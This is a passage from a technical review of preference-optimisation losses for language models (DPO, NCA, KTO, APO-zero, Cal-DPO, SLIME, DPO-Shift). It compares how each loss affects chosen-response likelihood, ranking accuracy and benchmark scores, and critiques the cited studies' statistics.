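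PRO-B, a version for single labelled responses, uses $-s\,r+\alpha D(r)$, up to scaling, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regulariser. The target value of $r$ satisfies $\sigma(r)=\tfrac12+s/\alpha$. For balanced labels, where $s=\pm\tfrac12$, the default $\alpha=2.5$ gives targets of ±0.85. The regulariser pulls $r$ back with a weight of at most $\alpha/2$. This limit mattered when the experimenters discarded 99% of the desirable responses in the HH data. PRO-B's win rate was 5.6% at the default $\alpha$, and raising $\beta$ did not fix this. At $\alpha=17.5$ the win rate was 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset.

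In the paper's plots of implicit rewards for Mistral-7B-sft on UltraFeedback, the chosen reward rose and then declined under DPO, but stayed positive throughout under NCA and both versions of PRO. The text doesn't list KTO among the losses that kept the chosen reward positive, and it gives no figures for the curves. With each loss at its best $\beta$, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2% for PRO-P, 18.4% for DPO, 17.4% for KTO and 17.2% for NCA.

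### SLIME

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, drop the reference model and build a loss from three terms. Let $\bar\ell_w$ and $\bar\ell_l$ be the average log probabilities per token of the two responses, $\ell_t$ the log probability of one rejected token, and $\Delta=\bar\ell_w-\bar\ell_l$. Softplus, $\log(1+e^t)$, is a smooth version of $\max(0,t)$. With the default settings, the loss is

$$-0.1\,\bar\ell_w+0.1\,\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in y_l}\big[\mathrm{softplus}(-\ell_t-1.25)^{2.5}\big]+\max(0,1.5-\Delta)\,\sigma\big(2.5(1-\Delta)\big).$$

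The last term widens the gap between the responses and vanishes once $\Delta$ reaches 1.5. The first is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. Afanasyev and Iov call it an anchoring term, but it does not compare the response's likelihood with any baseline, and its push is equally strong however likely the response already is. SLIME is therefore a pairwise loss with an added likelihood term, not a new way of scoring responses.

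The middle term is more unusual because it raises the probability of improbable tokens in the *rejected* response. Afanasyev and Iov use it to preserve the correct grammar and partial reasoning that rejected answers also contain. For responses of equal length, it pushes up a rejected token with a probability of 1% about 15 times as strongly as the supervised term pushes up a chosen token. Once the gap reaches 1.5, all the remaining terms push probabilities upwards.

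Afanasyev and Iov report benchmark scores but no likelihoods. Their evidence for the first term is that removing it cut Gemma3-4B's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21. Changing the exponent from 2.5 gave scores between 5.66 and 5.86, so part of the 6.15 may be luck, but all of these scores are higher than 5.21. They claim that SLIME consistently outperforms DPO, but on Llama3.2-3B, DPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, by 11.1 to 9.7, a difference within the margins of error.

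### The anchors side by side

The losses differ in whether the anchor moves during training and whether they ever stop pushing a response's implicit reward up or down. The table gives anchors and targets as implicit rewards.

| Loss | Anchor | Fixed or moving | Finite target or endless push | Needs pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | – | endless push on the margin | yes |
| NCA, pairwise | 0 | fixed | chosen 0.69, rejected endless | yes, or several scored responses |
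| KTO | $\beta$ times a KL estimate | moving | endless for both | no |
| APO-zero | 0 | fixed | endless for both | yes, though an unpaired form exists |
| APO-down | 0, for the chosen response | fixed | endless, both down | yes |
| Cal-DPO | +0.5 and −0.5 | fixed | finite for both, often out of reach at small $\beta$ | yes |
| BCO | midpoint of average rewards | moving | endless for both | no |
| PRO-P | 0 | fixed | +0.76 and −0.76 | yes, but PRO-B does not |
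| QRPO | $R_q-\beta\log Z$ | fixed for each response | finite | no, but needs scores |
| SLIME | none | – | chosen endless, margin push ends at a gap of 1.5 nats per token | yes |

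## The cost in preference accuracy and answer quality

An anchored loss can keep chosen responses probable but still produce a model that writes worse answers than one trained with a pairwise loss. Comparing the losses fairly requires tuning each one carefully, because a poor $\beta$ or learning rate can affect the results more than the choice of loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight losses in one training pipeline. On a model with eight billion parameters, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise ones by about five percentage points. On a smaller model, the gap was much narrower.

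### Eight losses in one pipeline

The pairwise losses were DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and the pointwise losses were NCA, APO-zero, Cal-DPO and ASFT. KTO was not included, but on preference pairs APO-zero is the same loss as KTO with the anchor fixed at zero. The APO-zero results therefore apply to that version of KTO, but they are little evidence of how KTO performs with a moving anchor.

SimPO, ORPO and ASFT don't use a reference model. SimPO compares the average log probability per token of the two responses and asks for a minimum gap. ORPO and ASFT use the odds of a response. Let $p$ be the geometric mean of its token probabilities and $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The preference terms are then

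$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w-\beta s_l),\qquad L_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

ORPO and ASFT use the same score, so comparing them isolates the effect of scoring responses together or separately. ASFT's anchor is at zero, which corresponds to an average token probability of one half rather than to the reference model.

In their original form, ORPO and ASFT have no $\beta$ and include an SFT term on the chosen response. Gorbatovski and colleagues added $\beta$ and moved the SFT into a separate stage, and both changes helped. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, then trained it with each loss. ORPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.1% without the SFT term and 13.4% with it. ASFT's was 16.4% without the term and 11.4% with it. An SFT term directly pushes up the likelihood of the chosen responses,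 so here the extra push came with worse answers. However, the model had already spent an epoch imitating the same responses, so it had less to gain from imitating them again.

Tuning $\beta$ had an even larger effect, raising ASFT's win rate on a summarisation task by 43.4 points over the version with $\beta=1$. The differences between tuned losses were all much smaller, so comparing losses at one shared $\beta$ may mostly measure how well that value suits each loss.

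For the main experiments on general instructions, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the models for one epoch of SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and one epoch on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and usually four learning rates for each loss, and reported the best run. On the 8B model, the grid had 36 runs for NCA, 18 for DPO and only 7 for SimPO. The best of a larger number of runs is more likely to score high by chance, which would have favoured NCA. But NCA, APO-zero and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so a still lower one might have improved them.

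### Where the pairwise losses lead

The table gives the results in per cent. "TL;DR" is the win rate of a 3B model's summaries against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o. "AE2" is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, and the maths columns are averages over six benchmarks.

| Loss | TL;DR, Llama 3B | AE2, Llama 3B | AE2, Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
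|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
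| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the summaries, every loss except ASFT had a win rate above 90%, and APO-zero's was the highest. The test used 500 prompts, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so only ASFT's is clearly different from the rest.

On general instructions with the 3B model, the pairwise losses led by an average of 0.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.4 on ArenaHard, but tied with the pointwise losses on MT-Bench. With the 8B model, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three tests, by an average of 4.9 points on ArenaHard and 5.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Without the length correction, the AlpacaEval 2 lead grew to 7.4 points, which suggests that the pairwise models also wrote longer answers. The order of the two groups on AlpacaEval 2 was the same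 when Gorbatovski and colleagues averaged the three best runs for each loss, so a single lucky setting doesn't explain the lead.

Mistral 7B showed the same separation. On ArenaHard, SimPO scored 22.3%, compared with 12.0% for NCA and 12.7% for Cal-DPO. The groups were closer on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 23.1% and Cal-DPO 22.5%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report $p=0.014$ for all four measures on the Llama 8B model, using a permutation test. Eight losses can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the $p$-value is the fraction of these divisions that produce a lead at least as large as the observed one. The smallest possible value is $1/70\approx0.014$, which occurs exactly when the four pairwise losses take the top four places. This $p$-value therefore adds no information to the ranking and doesn't reflect the size of the lead. The four measures also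 evaluate the same eight models, so they are not independent confirmations. On the 3B model, two measures gave 0.014, and the other two gave 0.057 and 0.443.

For mathematics, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on about 53,000 pairs from UltraInteract. The benchmarks have checkable answers, so a judge's taste can't affect the scores. The scores of the pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 7B but separated at 14B, where the pairwise losses led because of their results on harder problems. On the school-level questions of GSM8K, the pairwise losses averaged 86.7% and the pointwise losses 86.4%. On the competition problems of MATH500, the pairwise losses averaged 54.6% and the pointwise losses 50.8%.

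These results weaken the case for NCA as the safer choice for mathematics. In the comparison by Yuan, Cui and colleagues, DPO lowered Mistral-7B's maths average and NCA raised it. The best DPO run on Qwen2.5-7B used the same $\beta$ of 0.1 and the same learning rate, but raised the average from 22.2% to 30.2%, so better tuning of DPO can't explain the different outcome. The starting model and the mix of training data differed, and at least one of them must have a large effect.

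The cleanest evidence comes from comparisons that change only how the scores enter the loss. With the odds score, the pairwise version (ORPO) beat the pointwise one (ASFT) by 2.0 points on the 14B model. Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated the test with two more scores. The pairwise version led by 2.4 points with the score from AlphaPO, a method that reshapes the reward, and by 0.9 points with the score from a DPO variant that uses a different measure of divergence. On the 7B model, all three leads were below 0.7 points.

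Other comparisons also favor DPO, though less strongly. In the experiments with PRO, where each loss had its best $\beta$, DPO scored about one point higher than KTO and NCA on AlpacaEval 2. Yao and colleagues compared DPO with APO-zero on a model with only half a billion parameters and did not describe any tuning. The AlpacaEval win rates were 34.4% for DPO and 34.0% for APO-zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the experiment shows no difference. Both were within two points of the model's 32.9% before training.

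The lead of pairwise losses also depends on how much data is used for SFT. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used only 3% of UltraChat, ASFT outperformed ORPO and SimPO on the 8B model. Pairwise losses generally led when the share exceeded 5%. Once it reached about 10%, every loss scored at least 95% of what it did with the full dataset.

### The capacity explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to the level, which is the average score of the responses to each prompt. For a single pair, the level is $(r_w+r_l)/2$. If both rewards rise by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by $\varepsilon\,(b-a)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the weights on the preferred and rejected responses. This change is zero under a pairwise loss because the weights are equal, but they usually differ under a pointwise loss, so training also moves the level.

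In outcome B from the comparison with DPO, for example, the level is −3.5, and NCA raises it because NCA's upward weight exceeds its downward weight by 0.82. Raising the level doesn't change which response the model prefers. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, it uses capacity that could have gone to pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

However, that same move is also how an anchor helps the chosen likelihood. When the likelihoods of both responses have fallen together, NCA restores a displaced response by raising their level. If the explanation is correct, the higher chosen likelihood and the lower benchmark scores have a common cause, and even a better-designed pointwise loss couldn't keep the first while fully avoiding the second.

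Under this explanation, the gap should appear only when a task is moderately hard for the model. On an easy task, the model has enough capacity both to adjust the levels and to rank the pairs, so pointwise losses catch up. On a task that is too hard, it has too little capacity even to adjust the levels, and all losses do about equally well. Gorbatovski and colleagues classify the summaries as easy, general instructions as too hard for the 3B model, and the same instructions as moderately hard for the 8B model.

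They tested the mechanism on a small artificial problem in which a network receives one number for the prompt and one for the quality of a response, and outputs a score. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to the quality of both responses, which changes the level but carries no information about which response is better. They varied the network from one to eight hidden units and trained each version 1,000 times.

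To measure how much the levels still varied between prompts, they used the intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{level})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{all scores})}-1,$$

which runs from −1, when all the variation is within prompts, to 1, when it is all between them. Pointwise losses reduced this correlation, and pairwise losses left it higher. With one hidden unit, the accuracies on held-out pairs overlapped. With three units, the pairwise losses were more accurate, and with more than four the difference disappeared. Without the added bias, all the losses had the same accuracy at every size.

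The experiment shows that the mechanism can produce the observed pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism operates in language models. The toy network receives the quality of each response as an input, whereas a language model has to learn it from text. The difficulty of each real task is also hard to establish independently of the results, so almost any pattern of gaps could fit the explanation. A sharper test would use models much larger than the study's largest, which had 14 billion parameters. The gap should close again on those models if the mechanism is at work.

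The trained language models provide a partial check of this explanation. On the Llama 8B model, the intraclass correlation was higher after pairwise training, as predicted, but on the 3B model the results were mixed for both tasks. The intraclass correlation can't show how far the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves all the variances unchanged. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't report the chosen likelihoods for these models either, so it is unknown how much likelihood the pointwise losses preserved in exchange for the lower scores.

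### What the tuned settings imply

The weights suggest an explanation other than capacity. On the 8B model, the best $\beta$ was 0.003 for DPO and APO-zero, and 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO. The table shows the weights for a pair of responses whose log-ratios differ by 300 nats, both when the chosen response is unchanged and the rejected one has lost 300 nats, and when the reverse has happened.

| Loss | $\beta$ | Rejected has fallen, $a$ and $b$ | Chosen has fallen, $a$ and $b$ |
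|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.003 | 0.29 and 0.29 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| APO-zero | 0.003 | 0.25 and 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.25 |
| NCA | 0.0003 | 0.25 and 0.24 | 0.28 and 0.25 |

DPO pushes about two and a half times as hard on the pair the model misranks as on the pair it ranks correctly. NCA and APO-zero push about equally hard on both, so easy pairs still take up a large share of each update. This too could leave less of the update for difficult pairs, even if every prompt had the same level. The calculation doesn't show that this caused the gap, but a study could test it by giving misranked pairs extra weight in a pointwise loss.

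Such a small $\beta$ also weakens the anchor. NCA's target for the chosen response is $r_w=\ln2$, which at $\beta=0.0003$ requires a gain of about 2,310 nats, more than most responses could ever achieve. If the chosen response has fallen by 200 nats and the rejected one by 400, the ratio of upward to downward weight is 1.16 for NCA, 1.29 for APO-zero and 1.47 for Cal-DPO at their tuned settings. With the same drops at $\beta=0.1$, NCA would have almost no downward weight left and would push the chosen response up at nearly full strength.

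The search for NCA included values of $\beta$ up to 0.05, where the target is a gain of only 14 nats. The best answers came from a smaller $\beta$, at which the anchor corrects a fall much more gently. But DPO also did best at a small $\beta$, so part of the benefit may come from letting the model move further from its starting point.

### Ranking accuracy

Preference accuracy in the strict sense is about how a model scores given pairs. Reward accuracy measures this relative to the reference model, while ranking accuracy uses the model alone. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy for a range of public models and found that most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, both trained with DPO, each ranked only 42% of the pairs correctly. Correcting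 for the bias against long responses raised their scores to 54% and 53%, still close to chance. A model that perfectly optimised the DPO objective on the true preferences would score about 99% at a typical $\beta$, without the length correction.

The reference model accounts for much of the shortfall. Suppose it gives the rejected response a log probability $c$ nats higher than the chosen one. Training corrects the ranking only when the reward margin exceeds $\beta c$, and Chen, Malladi and colleagues express this as a threshold for the DPO loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. At $\beta=0.1$, the requirement looks like this:

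| Initial lead of the rejected response | Required margin | DPO loss at that margin | DPO weight at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 50 nats | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

If the rejected response in a pair starts 50 nats ahead, the pair's DPO loss must fall to about a hundredth of its starting value before the model ranks the pair correctly. By then, DPO's gradient on the pair is close to zero. The average loss over the dataset can also fall a great deal while such pairs remain misranked.

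Chen, Malladi and colleagues observed this in practice. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2-7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF comparisons, using three random seeds each. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked in the wrong order by the point of lowest validation loss. The loss fell mostly because margins widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly. These were training pairs, so the problem isn't just a failure to generalise.

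The required margin is the same for any loss used with the same reference model. NCA, KTO and APO-zero can in principle reach it, because they keep pushing the rejected response down. A loss with finite targets for both responses may not reach it. At $\beta=0.1$, the target gap between the log-ratios is 10 nats for Cal-DPO and about 15 for PRO-P. If the reference model favors the rejected response by 20 nats, a model that hits either target still ranks the pair wrongly. A smaller $\beta$ widens the target gap, so the limit matters less.

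A higher ranking accuracy doesn't always mean better answers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate while training Pythia-2.8B with DPO. Both rose early on, while the weights were still close to their starting values. Later, ranking accuracy continued to rise but the win rate fell, although the loss on test data was still improving. They suggest that too much pressure to increase the margin damages writing abilities that the model acquired before preference training. A somewhat lower ranking accuracy under an anchored loss could therefore be harmless, and might even accompany better answers.

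### Trading margin for chosen likelihood

Neither study measures how NCA, KTO or APO affects held-out reward accuracy. Chen, Malladi and colleagues examined models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. Gorbatovski and colleagues included NCA and APO-zero, but measured held-out pair accuracy only for the toy network. The gap of about five points in win rate therefore shouldn't be read as a gap in preference accuracy.

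A direct measurement does exist for DPO-Shift, the variant of DPO that Yang and colleagues developed. It multiplies the rejected response's reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_{\text{shift}}=-\log\sigma(r_w-f\,r_l)$$

The weights are

$$a=\sigma(f\,r_l-r_w),\qquad b=f\,a,$$

so the ratio $a/b$ is always $1/f$. Plain DPO corresponds to $f=1$. With any smaller factor, the loss is no longer blind to the level. At $f=0.9$, for example, it is 0.054 in outcome A and 0.079 in outcome B. DPO-Shift thus has a weak version of the property that makes anchored losses resist displacement, with a single number to control its strength.

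Yang and colleagues calculated how one training step with DPO-Shift differs from one step with DPO. Reducing the downward weight makes the chosen response more likely than it would be under DPO if the gradients of the two responses point in similar directions ($g_w\cdot g_l>0$). It narrows the margin if $g_w\cdot g_l<\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. For a fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback's test pairs, the first condition held for 71.4% of the pairs and the second for 81.7%. For this model and dataset, reducing the weight therefore usually trades some margin for a higher chosen likelihood.

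Training Llama 3-8B confirmed the tradeoff. A lower $f$ raised the chosen likelihood on the test pairs but narrowed the margins and reduced reward accuracy. At $f=0.9$ and 0.95, though, the chosen likelihood was clearly higher than under DPO and reward accuracy was almost the same. Even $f=0.99$ visibly raised the chosen likelihood. Yang and colleagues present the accuracies as plots and test no fixed factor below 0.5, so their results don't show how much accuracy would fall under a loss that pushes the chosen likelihood up much more strongly.

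The opposite change, setting $f=1.05$ to make the downward weight 5% larger than the upward one, soon made Llama 3-8B produce unreadable text. Small differences in the balance between the upward and downward pushes can evidently have large effects over a whole run, so the modest weight ratios of the tuned NCA and APO-zero models could still have preserved much of the chosen likelihood.

MT-Bench scores give an idea of how much answer quality falls. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B on UltraFeedback with a range of factors and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

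| $f$ | $a/b$ | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 6.17 | 6.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.00 | 6.51 | 6.88 |

At $f=0.5$, Llama scored 0.4 points below DPO and Qwen scored 0.7 below. Between 0.8 and 0.95 there was no consistent difference. Llama's lead of 0.2 points at 0.9 is smaller than its drop from 0.9 to 0.95, so chance could explain it. Yang and colleagues also tried changing $f$ during training. Qwen scored 7.04 in the best of these runs, but they tried six schedules for each model, so we would expect a few good scores by chance.

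A large improvement in the likelihood of chosen responses can leave answer quality, as measured by MT-Bench, almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's test set. It was 4.5 after training with $f=0.95$ and 19.0 after DPO, a difference of about 1.45 nats per token, or 290 nats over a 200-token response. On MT-Bench, Llama scored slightly lower with $f=0.95$ than with DPO, and Qwen scored the same with both.

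DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in a head-to-head test when $f$ was close to 1. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the answers to questions from UltraFeedback and another dataset. But the judge's prompt also included the dataset's reference answer, with instructions to consider both general quality and closeness to that answer. The closeness criterion favours a model that stays near the chosen responses, so the result is stronger evidence that DPO-Shift's answers resemble the dataset's than that they are better.

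## When raising the chosen likelihood helps and when it harms

Whether a higher chosen likelihood helps depends on how the chosen answers compare with the model's own. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero if the chosen answers are better and APO-down if they are worse. They tested this rule by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same four datasets for which they tracked held-out rewards.

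### Four datasets and five losses

One of the four datasets comes from CLAIR, short for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. Llama first answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model, then revises the answer with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the chosen response. GPT-4 Turbo is instructed to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needs no correction. In one example, Llama counted two Paris restaurants in a table that lists three. The revision corrects the count and mostly keeps the original outline.

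For the Stronger Preferred dataset, GPT-4 Turbo instead writes a new answer without seeing Llama's. GPT-4 Turbo therefore produces the chosen responses in both datasets, but those in CLAIR are more similar to the rejected ones. The two responses in a CLAIR pair share 43% of their tokens on average, compared with 24% in Stronger Preferred, 39% in the on-policy judged data and 18% in the off-policy judged data.

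D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with APO-zero, APO-down, DPO, paired KTO and plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses. They saved a checkpoint after each of the 18 epochs and tested every checkpoint on two versions of MixEval-Hard with different questions. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The table shows the change from these scores in percentage points, first for the best checkpoint and then for the mean of all 18.

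| Dataset | Version | APO-zero | APO-down | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | June | 7.65 / 2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 | 0.55 / −1.68 | 2.15 / 0.79 | 0.65 / −0.91 |
| CLAIR | August | 5.95 / 4.39 | −1.20 / −3.61 | 5.05 / 2.77 | 4.65 / 2.92 | 2.70 / 0.92 |
| Off-policy judge | June | 0.80 / −1.99 | 2.70 / 0.64 | 1.10 / −0.74 | −1.00 / −2.89 | −1.95 / −1.63 |
| Off-policy judge | August | 4.65 / 1.26 | 4.80 / 3.52 | 4.30 / 2.85 | 4.05 / 1.18 | 2.85 / 0.42 |
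| On-policy judge | June | 4.65 / 0.02 | 3.65 / 1.60 | 4.00 / 0.56 | 2.45 / −0.51 | 0.65 / −0.91 |
| On-policy judge | August | 5.35 / 2.19 | 4.25 / 3.06 | 5.20 / 2.71 | 5.05 / 1.13 | 4.20 / 2.55 |
| Stronger Preferred | June | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.20 / −5.21 | 2.45 / 0.49 |
| Stronger Preferred | August | −4.85 / −12.02 | 1.65 / 0.16 | −3.10 / −4.40 | 2.25 / 0.50 | 5.05 / 2.73 |

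The rule works best on CLAIR, where the chosen responses improve on Llama's own. The best APO-zero checkpoint gained 7.65 points over the starting model, while the best APO-down checkpoint was 1.05 points below it. APO-zero's mean is about eight points higher than APO-down's in both the June and August versions. On the off-policy data, where the chosen responses come mostly from weaker models, APO-down's mean is higher, by 2.6 points in the June version and 2.3 in the August version.

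Choosing the best checkpoint by its test result inflates every method's score. If 18 independent scores vary at random around the same mean, the highest is on average 1.8 standard deviations above it. The APO-zero scores on CLAIR had a standard deviation of 1.98 points in June, so this effect alone would turn a mean gain of 2.93 into a best gain of about 6.5. The best checkpoint closed 45% of the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4 Turbo, but the mean gain was only 17% of it. Successive checkpoints aren't independent, and the mean includes epochs that a developer would never use, so a fair estimate probably lies between the two.

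On the on-policy data, APO-zero has the best single checkpoint on both versions, while APO-down has the higher mean on both. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend APO-zero here because the better of two Llama answers is slightly better than Llama's average. But APO-down also gained more on AlpacaEval 2 with length correction (7.6 points, compared with 5.5 for APO-zero), so these results don't settle the choice.

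Some entries in the table are probably errors. For SFT on the off-policy data, the June mean is higher than the maximum, which is impossible. The June results for SFT on CLAIR and on the on-policy data are identical to the last digit. On Stronger Preferred, APO-zero and APO-down trade places between June and August, as they would if someone had swapped two rows. None of this affects the comparison of APO-zero and APO-down on CLAIR or on the off-policy data.

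### Good answers, unhelpful contrasts

Stronger Preferred shows that the quality of the chosen responses alone isn't enough to pick a loss. SFT on these responses improved the model in both versions, so raising their likelihood helped. DPO trained on the same chosen responses but lost at least three points even at its best checkpoint. The harm must therefore come from the contrast with the rejected responses, which differ from the chosen ones in many irrelevant ways.

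Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, study a setting in which this contrast has almost no effect. The chosen responses stay fixed, and the model writes new rejected responses throughout training. Probabilities always sum to one, so the average gradient over the model's own responses is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

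When $\beta$ is small, DPO pushes every rejected response down with nearly the same weight, and these pushes cancel on average. The remaining update is close to SFT on the chosen responses plus a weak pull towards the reference model. In a test on UltraFeedback, DPO with a small $\beta$ reached a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT. On GSM8K, DPO scored 79.7% and SFT 79.5%. An anchor is less necessary here because DPO already tends to raise the chosen likelihood.

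In the Stronger Preferred data, by contrast, Llama wrote the rejected responses once, before training, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues reused them for 18 epochs. As the model changes, it stops writing those responses, but the loss continues to push their likelihood down, and the pushes no longer cancel. This may partly explain why DPO did so much worse than SFT on this data.

An anchor is more useful when the chosen response is good and differs from the rejected one in only a few words. Such pairs are prone to likelihood displacement, and the model has to learn from the few words that differ. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) chose APO-zero over DPO for this reason, as its pairs differ by a single noun phrase or a special token. Results on CLAIR support this choice, with APO-zero's mean 4.6 points above DPO's in June and 1.6 points above it in August.

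### Does a higher chosen likelihood predict better answers?

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models with a higher chosen likelihood write better answers. They define likelihood over-optimisation as raising the likelihood so far that the answers get worse. The term follows the older idea of reward over-optimisation, in which a model's score on an imperfect measure improves while its real performance declines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) had found reward over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC, in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

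Shi and colleagues trained two Cohere Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. None of these is NCA, KTO or APO, although the hinge loss included a term that favors keeping the chosen response more likely than it is under the reference model. They tried six settings for each loss and regularly measured the average log probability per token of held-out chosen responses. They also used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models, and to estimate the trained models' probability of winning.

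The best answers often came from models with a moderate chosen likelihood. Models that combined the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood didn't give the best results either. A curve with one bend fitted the relationship between likelihood and win probability with about a quarter less error than a straight line. Adding a bend can never worsen the fit to the same points, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that there is a peak. The points also come from different stages and settings of training, so a moderate likelihood may partly reflect training for the right length of time.

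A better test is to change the likelihood directly. Shi and colleagues did this by adding an SFT term to DPO at several strengths. The term had little effect on the answers when it barely changed the chosen likelihood. When it raised the likelihood, the answers didn't always improve, which agrees with the DPO-Shift results.

On NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions with short answers, however, models with a higher chosen likelihood scored better. Shi and colleagues suggest that a higher likelihood helps a model recall learned facts, while a slightly lower one makes its answers more varied and helps with unfamiliar prompts. TriviaQA questions also account for about 4.0 of the 7.65 points that APO-zero gained on CLAIR. But training Llama with APO-down on the off-policy data also raised its TriviaQA score from 34.3% to 43.7%, so better recall doesn't require a loss that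 pushes the chosen likelihood up.

Shi and colleagues also looked for signs that the chosen likelihood has fallen too far. One sign comes from the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly among them. Suppose the token in the chosen response has a probability of 0.8 and the only other token has 0.2. The entropy is 0.72 bits. If training lowers the chosen token to 0.5, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and the model's answers become more varied. If the chosen token then drops to 0.2, the entropy falls back to 0.72 bits, but the other token is now more probable. A rise followed by a fall can therefore mean that other tokens have become more probable than the chosen ones. Under DPO and IPO, the win probability often began to fall when the entropy did.

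The hinge loss produced a different warning sign, in which entropy kept rising but the total probability of the ten most likely tokens fell. The model then picks unlikely tokens more often, so its text can become random or mix languages. Developers should therefore plot both measures.

The average chosen likelihood also doesn't show which tokens became less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. One token that falls from 0.5 to 0.0001 lowers the log probability of the whole response by 8.5 nats. With a regulariser that targets such tokens, the chosen responses kept about the same likelihood throughout DPO training. Inspecting the tokens whose probabilities fell most can show whether the model has only changed its wording or has become less likely to take a correct step.

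### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

Weak chosen responses can still be useful if the model learns from how they differ from the rejected ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered UltraFeedback to keep only answers from models weaker than the Llama models they trained. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on the chosen answers lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

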